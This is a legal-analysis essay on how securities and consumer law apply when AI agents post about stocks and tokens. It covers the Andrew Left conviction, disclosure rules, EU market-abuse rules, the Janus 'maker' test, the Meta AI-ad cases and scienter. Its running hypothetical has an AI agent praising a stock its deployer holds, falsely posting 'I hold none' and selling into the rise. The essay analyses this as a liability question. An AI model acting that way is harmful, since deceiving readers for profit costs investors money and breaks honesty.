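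On June 1, 2026, the jury convicted Left on the scheme count and 12 other fraud counts, and acquitted him on four. The U.S. Attorney's Office did not name the four companies involved in the acquittals, so the verdict doesn't show that jurors accepted every episode described here. The Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* puts his profits above $21 million. The New York Law Journal gives at least $16 million, the figure in the original charges. According to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026), Left sought a mistrial because the jurors had filled in an old verdict form, on which they also found him guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that was not part of the trial.

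In late August, he still intended to appeal. Sentencing was set for August 31, with a maximum of 25 years on the scheme count. A criminal appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which decided *Zweig*. The SEC's separate civil case over the same conduct survived a motion to dismiss in April 2025.

Left's appeal will probably concern, in part, his disclaimer, which warned readers that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors replied that he knew he would trade and should have said so, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objects that the judge's instruction on half-truths came from *Omnicare*, a Supreme Court case about statements that companies file when they sell shares to the public. Left filed no such statement and owed his followers no fiduciary duty.

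Block's objection seems weak on who must avoid half-truths, because Rule 10b-5 bans them for "any person". It seems stronger on what a post implies. "Citron long $XL" doesn't obviously imply that Citron will stay long until tomorrow. The $60 target and the order to sell at $27.50 both strengthen that implication.

Other short sellers have already responded, without waiting for the appeal. Muddy Waters now warns that it intends to cover most and "possibly all" of its position once it publishes. Kerrisdale Capital tells readers to assume that it shorted heavily just before publication and will buy back heavily just after. A deployer could put a similar warning in each post. A statement in the agent's profile that its operator "may hold positions" would disclose much less, since the company in the example already knows that it will sell at $6.50.

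A lawful trade can look bad just because it is fast. Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who attended most of the trial, thought the government's real objection was to taking a large position, publishing and then quickly closing the position. Quick exits are normal for trading software. Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Conviction Is a Social Media Securities Fraud Signal* (2026), whose lead author helped prosecute the Texas promoters, notes that repeated statements followed by contrary trades can be evidence of intent on their own. But in the cases against Left, Gallagher and the promoters, the government also had private messages, including one in which Left compared trading against Cronos's small investors to taking "candy from a baby".

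### Payment for promotion

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 requires anyone who publicly describes a security in return for payment from "an issuer, underwriter, or dealer" to disclose the payment and its amount. This duty applies even if the description is true or unfavourable. In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle SEC charges that she had promoted a crypto token, which the SEC treated as a security, without disclosing her $250,000 fee. Her post had carried the hashtag "#ad". A label on X that marks an agent's post as a paid partnership would also fall short, because it doesn't give the amount.

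Suppose a company has paid the deployer $10,000 and the agent posts praise of the company's stock. The post must mention the $10,000, and "I am not paid for this" would also be false. If the agent posts nothing, Section 17(b) doesn't apply, because nobody has published anything.

If the $10,000 came from another shareholder who wants to sell, Section 17(b) probably doesn't apply either, since an ordinary shareholder isn't an issuer, underwriter or dealer. The same gap may explain why prosecutors treated Left's hedge-fund payments as part of a fraud rather than charging him with touting. Under Rule 10b-5, a flat denial of the payment would still be a false statement, and praise that leaves it out could be a half-truth. A regulator can bring Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(b) claims together. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Joseph R. Earle, Jr* (2023), a judge in the U.S. District Court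 for the Southern District of California considered the Rule 10b-5 duty to disclose separately from the Section 17(b) claim, and refused to dismiss the case against one of the promoters.

The SEC also accused the software entrepreneur John McAfee in 2020 of taking more than $23 million in digital assets to promote new tokens on Twitter, and of telling investors who asked that nobody was paying him. McAfee died in 2021.

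### Advisers and publishers

An investment adviser has a duty to disclose even if it says nothing misleading. The Investment Advisers Act broadly defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Advisers are fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first, and since *Capital Gains* that duty has included telling clients about material conflicts of interest. If the small company were an advisory firm whose agent put clients' money into the stock, the firm would have to tell those clients about its own 40,000 shares, whether or not the agent posted about the stock. The SEC has enforced this duty against robo-advisers, which advise clients mainly through software.

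The small company in the example is probably not an adviser, because nobody pays it for advice. That could change if it sold subscriptions to the agent's posts. It would then want to rely on the exclusion for publishers of genuine financial publications "of general and regular circulation".

In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court considered how far that exclusion goes. Christopher Lowe lost his adviser registration after criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's funds, but he kept selling stock newsletters. The Court let him continue because the newsletters gave everyone the same impersonal advice. It read the exclusion as covering disinterested commentary published on a regular schedule, but not promotion by touts or bulletins timed to market events.

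An AI agent's posts could fail this test. Posts that praise a stock the company is about to sell aren't disinterested, and posts timed to the company's own trades don't follow a regular schedule. Agents also answer people individually, and personal advice can fail the test too. In *SEC v. Park* (2000), the SEC alleged that an internet stock-picker known as Tokyo Joe had scalped his own subscribers. A federal court in Illinois refused to treat him as a mere publisher at that stage of the case, partly because he allegedly gave subscribers personal advice by e-mail and in a chat room. An agent that tells individual subscribers what to do with their savings looks more like Park than Lowe.

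Winning the publisher argument would spare the company only an adviser's duties. Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(b) apply to publishers too.

### Large holdings

Under Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a registered class of voting shares must report it publicly. Investors who might seek to influence the company whose shares they bought generally have five business days to report, and they must also describe their plans. This duty applies whether or not the investor posts anything, so it is the only one that could apply to the small company if its agent bought the shares and said nothing.

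The 40,000 shares probably wouldn't exceed 5% of the other firm, though. They would do so only if the firm had fewer than 800,000 shares in total, which would make it worth less than $4 million at $5.00 a share. Even then, an agent that bought on Monday and sold on Tuesday would have sold its shares before the report was due.

Reporting a stake also doesn't shield the holder from claims over misleading statements about the asset. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Ryan Cohen, an investor with hundreds of thousands of Twitter followers, bought a 9% stake in the retailer Bed Bath & Beyond. Shareholders later sued him over, among other things, a tweet containing a smiling moon emoji, which they took to mean that the price would rise. In 2023 the judge let that claim proceed. Readers already knew that Cohen owned the stock, so the dispute was about whether he had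 misled them about where its price was headed.

### Tokens that are not securities

Many tokens that AI agents promote fall outside all these rules. In February 2025 SEC staff took the view that a typical memecoin is not a security. If the agent had bought 40,000 such tokens instead of shares, the rules on touting, advisers and large holdings would not apply, and neither would Rule 10b-5.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has a similar anti-fraud rule. Rule 180.1 copies much of Rule 10b-5 and covers ordinary sales of commodities as well as derivatives. Federal courts have accepted that cryptocurrencies can be commodities. The statute behind the rule explicitly allows traders to withhold private information that affects the price, unless a statement would mislead without it. Falsely denying a holding is therefore as risky for a commodity token as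 for a stock, and posting nothing is as safe. In 2021 the CFTC used the rule against McAfee, alleging that he had bought tokens, promoted them on Twitter and sold as prices rose.

Rule 180.1 does not separately require disclosure of a fee, but consumer law fills part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices. Its endorsement guides call for clear disclosure of any link to the seller that people wouldn't expect and that could affect how they judge the endorsement. Since 2023 the guides have defined an endorser as someone who is, or appears to be, an individual, group or institution. This definition seems broad enough to cover an AI agent with a name and a personality. If a token's creator pays the agent's deployer for praise, the post should disclose the payment.

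The guides apply less clearly to a position that the deployer bought on the open market, because they mainly cover an endorser's link to someone else's product. The FTC could argue that a company about to sell its tokens is itself the seller. Private plaintiffs can't sue under the FTC's statute, so a reader who lost money would have to sue under state consumer law or for common-law fraud.

### The European rules

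EU law comes much closer to a general duty to disclose a position when speaking. Under Article 12(2)(d) of the Market Abuse Regulation, a person commits market manipulation if they take a position in a financial instrument, voice an opinion about it in traditional or electronic media, and then profit from the effect on its price, without having disclosed the conflict of interest "in a proper and effective way" at the same time as the opinion. The opinion needn't be false, and the rule doesn't depend on what readers would have inferred.

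Leaving aside the state of mind required, the company in the example would meet every part of this description if the stock traded on an EU venue. It bought at $5.00, its agent praised the stock, and it made $60,000 when the price rose. It would still meet the description if the post left out "I hold none". Acting outside the EU wouldn't exempt the company, because the regulation applies wherever a person acts. Many small US stocks are also covered, since they trade on a Frankfurt market that counts as an EU venue. Article 12(2)(d) would not apply if the agent had stayed silent, because it would have voiced no opinion, or if the price had fallen and the company had lost money. In the second case, a false "I hold none" could still breach the regulation's more general ban on false or misleading information.

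The EU provision may be less useful against someone like Left, who often announced that he was long or short. A court would have to decide whether disclosing the conflict means disclosing the position, the planned exit, or both.

Article 20 applies earlier, since it requires neither a trade nor a profit. People who produce or spread investment recommendations must take reasonable care to present them objectively and disclose their interests. Analysts, investment firms and others whose main business is making recommendations are covered even if they only imply a suggestion. Anyone else is covered only if they directly propose a particular investment decision. An agent that posts "buy this below $6" has made such a proposal, but one that posts "great company" may not have.

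Detailed rules under Article 20 require professionals, and amateurs who repeatedly present themselves as experts, to disclose any net position above 0.5% of the issuer's share capital. In the example, 40,000 shares would exceed that threshold if the firm had fewer than eight million shares, which at $5.00 a share would make the firm worth less than $40 million. A firm with thinly traded stock could realistically be that small, but it is unlikely to be small enough for 40,000 shares to exceed the American 5% threshold. The same rules require recommendations to name the people involved in producing them, and it is unclear how this would work if no person saw the post before it went out.

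For crypto-assets, Article 91 of the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) repeats the ban on voicing an opinion while holding an undisclosed position. It has applied since the end of 2024. An agent that buys a token, praises it and sells at a profit without disclosing the position can therefore break EU law, whereas a US regulator would have to show that the praise was misleading. But MiCA has no equivalent of Article 20, and its market-abuse rules cover only assets that a trading platform has admitted to trading or been asked to admit. A memecoin that trades only through decentralised software may fall outside them.

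### Whose interest counts

A crypto agent might truthfully post "my wallet holds none of this token" while its deployer holds a million of the tokens in another wallet. The post is still likely to mislead, because readers want to know whether whoever is behind the account gains from their buying. Under Rule 10b-5 or Rule 180.1, it is therefore safer to disclose the deployer's whole position, and checking only the agent's own wallet before each post wouldn't be enough.

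Some of the other rules settle this more directly. Section 17(b) covers payments that a publisher receives "directly or indirectly", so it applies whether the fee goes to the agent's wallet or the deployer's bank account. Section 13(d) attributes shares to whoever has the power to vote or sell them and adds up the holdings of people who act together, so a company can't stay below 5% by spreading its shares among five agents. Under the EU's detailed rules on recommendations, a firm must also disclose relevant interests elsewhere in its corporate group if the people producing the recommendation know of them or could reasonably be expected to.

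The developer's interest usually matters less. If the company that built the model owns some of the same stock but neither chose the post nor knew about it, a reader probably wouldn't take "I hold none" as a claim about that company, and US rules don't require the deployer to investigate its supplier's investments. The developer's interest matters more if the developer pays for favourable posts, takes a share of the profits, or designs the agent to promote an asset the developer owns. In crypto, the developer is often also the deployer, so an undisclosed stake in the developer's personal wallet is the deployer's own.

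Disclosure is a harder question when a brokerage supplies the same ready-made agent to thousands of customers. One customer's copy could post praise for a stock and truthfully say that the customer holds none, even though many of the other customers do. Unless the customers are acting together, the post probably doesn't have to mention the others' holdings. But if the brokerage held a large position in the stock and had tuned the agent to recommend it, readers would most need to know about the brokerage's position, and the customer whose account carried the post might not know about it.

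## Whose statement it is in law

When a brokerage's ready-made agent posts through a customer's account, the customer, the brokerage and the model's developer have all contributed to the post. But Rule 10b-5's ban on false statements applies only to whoever "makes" the statement, and the Supreme Court reads that word narrowly.

### Makers and disseminators

*Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) was about prospectuses that suggested the Janus mutual funds discouraged market timing, a kind of rapid trading that costs long-term investors money. Investors alleged that the funds' management company was secretly permitting it. That company ran the funds from day to day and had helped write the prospectuses. But the funds belonged to a separate legal entity with its own board, and the prospectuses went out in that entity's name.

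The Court held by five votes to four that the management company was not the maker. The maker is whoever has "ultimate authority over the statement" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, 2026), meaning the final say on its wording and on whether to publish it. The Court compared the management company to a speechwriter, who may draft every word of a speech, while the speaker controls its content and takes the credit or blame. It added that when a statement appears in someone's name, that is strong evidence that it is theirs alone.

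The government had argued that to "make" a statement means to create it. The Court rejected this definition because it would let investors sue anyone who supplied a false sentence for someone else to use, which would get around the bar on private suits against people who only help with a fraud. Justice Breyer, dissenting, gave the example of managers who write a false prospectus and fool the board as well as the public. Under the Court's rule, the board would have authority over the statement but no guilty mind, and the guilty managers would not be its makers.

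*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) closed part of that gap. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker at a small brokerage, e-mailed prospective investors that a client company had $10 million in "confirmed assets". He knew that the company had just written off most of what it claimed to own, leaving less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the content and approved the e-mails, so under *Janus* the boss was the maker of the statements. The Supreme Court still held Lorenzo liable under the parts of the rule that cover fraudulent schemes, because he had knowingly sent false statements with intent to defraud. It suggested that someone with only a tangential role, such as a mailroom clerk, would usually not be liable.

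### A post that nobody approved

Suppose the small company's agent decides by itself to post "I hold none", and nobody at the company sees the post until the shares are gone. The company still has a good deal of authority over that statement, because it owns the X account, could have required approval for each post, and can delete posts or switch the agent off. Under *Janus*, the maker of a statement is whoever has authority over it, even if they don't use that authority every time. Lower courts have generally treated executives who sign a company's filings as makers, even if their staff did the drafting. The profile should also name the company as operator, and the Court called that kind of attribution strong evidence of who made a statement.

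On this view, the developer is like a speechwriter, because its model produced the words but the developer had no say in whether the company would publish them.

A defence lawyer would answer that a speaker sees the speech beforehand and can cross out a line. The company never saw the statement and couldn't have predicted it, because the model's output is probabilistic. The lawyer would say that the company's authority over the content was therefore nominal, and that no human exercised it. The lawyer could add that the power to stop a post isn't enough to make the statement the company's own, because X has that power over every post on its network. In *Janus*, the Court said that merely hosting a document on a website does not show that the host adopts it as its own statement.

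The comparison with X seems to hurt the company more than it helps, because the company, not X, set up the account, gave the agent a goal, and put its name on the profile as the operator. The defence would also reward companies for not reading what they publish. A court would probably call the company the maker of the statement, although none appears to have applied *Janus* to an AI agent's post yet.

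The question is harder if a promoter puts the X account in the name of a separate company that owns nothing. *Janus* treated the funds and their manager as legally separate, so the empty company might be the statement's only maker. A reader who sued would then have to hold the promoter liable under *Lorenzo* or the rules on agency and control.

A deployer could also lock the account's password in hardware that the deployer can't open, so that only the agent can post. Nobody would then have authority, in the ordinary sense, over later posts. A court could say that by locking the password away, the deployer chose to communicate whatever the agent would write. That stretches the test, because it gives the deployer authority over a statement that didn't yet exist.

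When a customer uses a brokerage's ready-made agent, who counts as the maker of a statement may depend on the agent's settings. If the customer owns the account and can veto posts, the customer looks like the maker. If the brokerage writes the posting instructions and the customer can't change them, the brokerage has the better claim to ultimate authority over the content, even though the customer's name is on the profile.

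*Lorenzo* requires a person who knows that the statement is false, so it adds little when an agent lies unprompted and matters more when somebody knows. If a junior employee without authority over the account wrote "say we don't own it" into the agent's instructions, that employee might not be the maker but would have knowingly arranged for the false statement to be published. The same is true of an employee who sees the agent repost a stranger's false claim that the company has sold its shares, and pays to promote the repost.

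### The Meta advertising cases

The closest rulings so far on false investment claims written by AI concern advertisements on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, investors in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock, sued over advertisements that appeared to show well-known financial figures endorsing free investment groups. One advertisement, from an account called "AI Investment", featured Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, and promised daily returns of 30 to 40%.

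People who clicked ended up in groups on WhatsApp, another Meta service, where fake advisers urged them to buy the stock. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), the price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in about a week in January 2025. Meanwhile, the scammers' partners were selling from a secret holding of 240 million shares. When the market learned of it on January 30, the price fell 98%, to 15 cents. The investors say they lost more than $300 million.

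They sued Meta under California law for helping the fraud, among other things, and Meta relied on Section 230. Under that statute, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. The service loses this protection if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. In the Ninth Circuit, the test is whether the service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful.

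On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces his order at length. The order describes three of Meta's advertising tools. Flexible Format chooses the images and layout that Meta predicts will perform best. Dynamic Creative mixes an advertiser's pictures, text and audio into new combinations for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and alter images. The complaint alleged that the scammers used these tools to produce at least 86 variations of the Subramanian advertisement.

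Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who prompted Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement asking people if they wanted to make 10% a week. The tool used that line and added others, including a promise of steady weekly income from "our proven system". Seeborg reasoned that scammers may have inspired such language, but that it was "still the creation of Meta". He followed a 2024 ruling in *Forrest v. Meta Platforms*, in which a similar argument overcame Meta's Section 230 defense. The plaintiff in that case was a businessman whom scammers had impersonated in cryptocurrency advertisements.

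Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, object that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest, which is the usual reason for calling a tool neutral. They also point out that Seeborg didn't need to call the text Meta's creation, since a material contribution would have been enough to defeat Section 230. The distinction matters because a contributor is usually liable only if it knew of the wrong, while a creator can be liable directly, and some claims don't require knowledge.

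Their objection has some force where the tool only restyles a lie that the advertiser typed in, and less where the tool adds a false claim of its own, such as "proven system". But the fake endorsement seems to have been the lie that mattered most to the *Bouck* investors, and it was presumably the scammers' idea. At trial the investors might have struggled to show that Meta's software had added much to it. The March ruling didn't settle this, because at that stage a judge takes the complaint's allegations as true.

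Meta also argued that it didn't know about the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg found this "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software and the advertisements were ridiculous on their face. Tushnet, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, replies that Meta really didn't know about these particular advertisements, and that the ruling penalises a company for choosing automated review over no review. She also asks how investors could reasonably have relied on advertisements that were so obviously absurd. Seeborg could give a similar answer to a deployer that leaves posting to an agent and pleads ignorance, although knowledge under California law is a separate question from scienter under Rule 10b-5.

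The same judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, on the same day. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used to promote penny stocks. One of the stocks, Pheton Holdings, lost about 90% of its value within minutes. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had made the advertisements and that Meta's systems had then shown them to the people most likely to respond. They argued that this amplification made Meta a co-developer of the content.

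In *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Seeborg called that theory "nothing more than an averment of facilitation", because the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements and Meta's targeting tools were neutral as to content. On the same day, therefore, Seeborg found that Section 230 protected Meta for choosing who saw a fraudulent advertisement, but not for allegedly writing part of one.

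The *Suddeth* plaintiffs' new complaint may be weaker than their first. According to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026), they dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp chats, where other users wrote the messages. At a hearing in August, Seeborg called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

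### How beating Section 230 sank the investors' claims

On June 11, 2026, less than three months after the *Bouck* investors' earlier success, Seeborg dismissed their case, applying the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA).

In 1995 Congress made federal securities class actions harder to bring, chiefly by requiring plaintiffs to plead fraud in more detail. Lawyers responded by bringing similar cases under state law. SLUSA stopped this by barring state-law class actions that allege a misrepresentation or deception in connection with buying or selling a covered security, which broadly means one listed on a national exchange.

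The investors' theory of the case met each of those conditions. To get around Section 230, they had to say that Meta helped write the false advertisements, and their *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) described the advertisements as "created by Meta". But if Meta wrote false statements that led people to buy listed shares, the suit is about misrepresentation in a securities purchase, and SLUSA bars class actions for that under state law. If they had said that Meta only carried other people's lies, SLUSA might have been easier to avoid, but Section 230 would have protected Meta.

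The investors argued that the advertisements weren't connected to their share purchases, because they never named the stock and only drew people into groups where others recommended it. Seeborg answered with a Ninth Circuit precedent, *Fleming v. Charles Schwab*, under which a false statement can be connected to a purchase without mentioning the security, as long as it made a significant difference to the decision to buy. The investors had said that without the fake endorsements they would never have joined the groups, and so would never have bought the shares. If that was true, SLUSA applied, and if it wasn't, the claims failed anyway because the advertisements hadn't caused the losses.

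The dismissal leaves the investors free to sue under federal securities law, but this may be worse for them. Their main claim was that Meta had aided and abetted fraud, and federal law gives private plaintiffs no such claim. They would have to show that Meta was the maker of the advertisements, or that it knowingly spread them with intent to defraud, as Lorenzo did. The second option raises the Section 230 problem again, because Section 230 protects the spreading of other people's content. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman doubts that the investors will try and thinks it would be difficult or impossible to hold Facebook liable on such claims.

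SLUSA applies only to class actions and to suits on behalf of more than 50 people, so the reader who lost $2,000 on the small company's post could still sue alone under state fraud law. It also doesn't apply to memecoins that aren't securities or to most shares that trade only off-exchange, which may well include a thinly traded stock. Readers of an agent's posts about such assets could bring a state-law class action that the *Bouck* investors couldn't.

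Two more cases ended the same way on July 17. The plaintiffs in *Daigneau v. Meta Platforms* and *Irving v. Meta Platforms* had bought shares in Ostin Technology and Jayud Global Logistics after seeing similar advertisements. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* puts the losses at nearly $30 million. WilmerHale (2026), which defended Meta, identifies the judge as William Orrick. Goldman quotes him as agreeing with Seeborg that SLUSA barred the claims. Two judges of the same court have accepted the argument, but neither ruling binds other courts.

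An appeal may produce a ruling that does bind them. In August, *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that investors in two related cases had appealed after a judge dismissed both in a single order. The description fits *Daigneau* and *Irving*. No appeal or new federal complaint has surfaced in *Bouck*.

The question of whether Section 230 covers text that a platform's own AI writes may take longer to reach an appeals court. Meta had no need to appeal the March ruling after winning *Bouck* on other grounds. On August 10, in a different case against Meta and TikTok, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit, as MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026) reported. A company that loses on Section 230 early in a case must therefore wait until the case ends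 to appeal that point, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains, and many cases settle before then.

### No court has held Meta to be the maker

The *Bouck* investors sued under California law, so Seeborg had no reason to decide who the maker was under the federal Rule 10b-5, and he did not. Some accounts of these cases report a much broader ruling. The web article *Social Media AI Ads Now Carry Legal Risk*, for instance, wrongly states that the court treated platforms as possible makers under that rule when their AI has "ultimate authority" over an advertisement.

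Seth Oranburg, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, proposed the idea in the Bloomberg Government article in April. He reasoned that if a platform's generative AI controls the assembled content of an investment advertisement, the platform may be the advertisement's maker under *Janus*. He wrote that no court had yet addressed the argument.

The argument works best for a tool like Dynamic Creative. If Meta's software builds a different version for each viewer, the scammer may never see the advertisement that a particular victim saw, and only Meta could have known its exact wording. But the scammer still decides to run the campaign, supplies the message and pays for it. The Court's refusal in *Janus* to read "make" as "create" is also an obstacle. Seeborg's finding that some of the text could be Meta's creation addresses the Section 230 test of who was responsible for the content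 even in part, not the *Janus* test of who had the final say over it.

If a court accepted Oranburg's argument, deployers of AI agents would find it very hard to deny that they are makers. The small company has more control over its own agent's account than Meta has over whether a customer runs an advertisement.

### Deployer, developer and platform compared

Applied to a false "I hold none" that an agent posts without approval, the three tests give these results:

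| | Maker (*Janus*) | Disseminator (*Lorenzo*) | Protection under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Probably yes, if it owns the account and can change or stop the posts | Only if someone there knows the post is false and means to deceive | Very unlikely |
| Developer | Probably not, unless it also controls what the account posts | Rarely, since it seldom knows about the post | Doubtful, because its model wrote the words |
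| Platform | Not for hosting; untested where its own AI writes the text | Only with knowledge and intent to defraud | Yes for hosting and amplifying; after *Bouck*, doubtful for text its own AI writes |

Section 230 probably does not protect the small company that deployed the agent. The statute covers users of online services as well as the companies that run them, so the company could argue that it merely used X and that the developer's model provided the words. But a user who is even partly responsible for a post loses the protection, and the company probably was partly responsible, because it gave the agent its goal and its account.

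Goldman suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 doesn't protect a developer for new material its model generates, as opposed to text the model copies word for word from a user or a source. On that reading, the developer would have no protection if an agent invented the sentence "I hold none", but could still claim protection if the company had typed the sentence into the instructions and the agent repeated it exactly. Even without Section 230 protection, a plaintiff would still need a claim against the developer, and under Rule 10b-5 a speechwriter isn't the maker of the statement.

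A company can also hold more than one of these roles. If X's AI model, Grok, wrote a false reply about a stock and posted it from an account that X controls, X would have written the words, chosen to publish them and put its name on them. Section 230 would probably not protect X, and under *Janus* X would be much more like the small company than like a website hosting someone else's document.

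## What state of mind the law requires

Even if a court decides that the small company made its agent's statement "I hold none", the reader who bought at $6.50 still has to prove scienter. Rule 10b-5 doesn't cover honest or merely careless mistakes, even if the speaker profited from them. When an AI agent writes the post, there may be no human who knew it was false, or even that it existed.

### Intent and recklessness

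The requirement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). The accounting firm Ernst & Ernst audited a small Chicago brokerage for two decades while the brokerage's president, Leston Nay, took customers' money for high-yield accounts that didn't exist. Nay let nobody else open his mail, even when he was away. The customers argued that a proper audit would have uncovered this habit and then the fraud, but they accused the auditors only of "inexcusable negligence", not dishonesty.

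They lost because the Court held that a private plaintiff must show "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". The Court relied mainly on the wording of Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which authorises Rule 10b-5. Words such as "manipulative" and "device" describe deliberate conduct, and the SEC can't make a rule broader than the statute.

The Court left open whether recklessness could be enough. Federal appeals courts have since accepted it, though some insist on a "severe" or "deliberate" kind. CalCorporateLaw's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* quotes a definition that many courts use. The conduct must be "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care", and it must create a danger of misleading investors that the defendant knew about or could not have missed. The definition excludes "inexcusable negligence", so Nay's customers would probably have lost under it too.

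Recklessness isn't enough for some statements. In *Newtyn Partners, LP v. Alliance Data Sys. Corp* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, required actual knowledge that the statement was false when it concerns "soft" information, such as a prediction or an opinion. "This stock will double" is soft information, while the number of shares in a brokerage account is hard information. A plaintiff in those states would therefore find it easier to sue over the agent's denial of its holdings than over its praise of the stock.

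### What a plaintiff must show before seeing the logs

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the complaint that begins a private lawsuit must state facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter. The U.S. Supreme Court defined that standard in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007). Shareholders of Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, alleged that its chief executive kept announcing healthy demand while demand was falling. The stock dropped from a high of $67 to $15.87. The Court held that a judge must compare the guilty explanation with the innocent ones. The complaint meets the standard if the guilty explanation is "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference", so a plaintiff can satisfy it even when an innocent explanation is equally compelling.

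This comparison is difficult for the reader in the example, because the post alone doesn't show which of the four possible causes produced it. If a judge considers all four equally likely, the theory that the company ordered the lie ties with each of the others but has only a one-in-four chance of being true. The Court's phrase "any opposing inference" leaves some room to compare the theories one at a time, but few judges would call a one-in-four chance "cogent".

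The agent's logs might show which explanation is right, but the company has them. The 1995 Act generally postpones discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, until the judge has decided whether the complaint survives. The reader may therefore have to write the complaint without the logs, even if it won't survive without them. The SEC doesn't have this problem, because it can subpoena records before it sues and the "strong inference" rule doesn't apply to it.

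Evidence of motive can help show what a defendant knew or intended. Under *Tellabs*, personal financial gain can weigh heavily in favor of finding the required state of mind, while in *Newtyn* the executives' trades weighed against it. Investors in *Newtyn* alleged that executives had spun off a loyalty-points business knowing that it would fail. But the new company's chief executive had acquired about $475,000 of its stock, and its finance chief had bought $50,000 worth a month before a major customer announced that it was leaving. The judges thought it made little sense for the two to acquire stock in a company they expected to collapse.

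The small company did the opposite and sold everything at $6.50. However, if the agent chose when to sell, the timing is evidence of the agent's plan, not of what anyone at the company intended. An instruction to sell at $6.50 that a human wrote before the post would be much better evidence of that person's intent.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company can act only through people, so courts usually look for a particular person with a guilty mind. They disagree about which people count. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected a complaint from investors about false statements on the quality of surgical gowns. A California jury had already found that the companies behind the gowns intentionally misled consumers, and the investors named three employees who knew of problems with the gowns. But the investors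 hadn't specified what part those employees played in writing or reviewing the statements, as Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Knowledge of Employees Who Played No Role* (2020) explains.

Under the approach described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Gordon Discusses Second Circuit Decision on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud* (2020), the state of mind that matters is that of the people responsible for making or spreading the statement. If no human wrote, reviewed or approved the agent's post, a plaintiff cannot identify anyone whose state of mind would count.

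*Second Circuit Opinion on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud Class Actions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) notes an exception for "exceedingly rare instances". The usual illustration comes from the Seventh Circuit's 2008 decision in *Tellabs*, after the Supreme Court sent the case back. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it sold none, a court could infer that some senior person knew, even if the plaintiff couldn't say who. That inference is reasonable because announcements of that size normally need approval from people who know the business, so it doesn't work for an agent that posts without approval.

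The Sixth Circuit considers the state of mind of a wider group of people. Since *In re Omnicare* (2014), that group has included people who supplied information or wording for a statement, and directors and senior managers who tolerated it after it came out. If a director knows about the 40,000 shares, sees "I hold none" the next morning and leaves it up, the director's knowledge could therefore establish the company's scienter in that court.

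A more aggressive approach is to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Otherwise, a firm could avoid knowledge by dividing information among its staff. Suppose a bookkeeper at the small company has seen the 40,000 shares on a brokerage statement, and a marketing assistant has seen the post but knows nothing about the shares. Together they have both facts, though neither knows that the post is false. Most courts won't combine employees' knowledge in this way to find securities fraud. Doing so may establish that the company knew the post was false, but it is hard to see how it could establish an intention to deceive when both employees are innocent.

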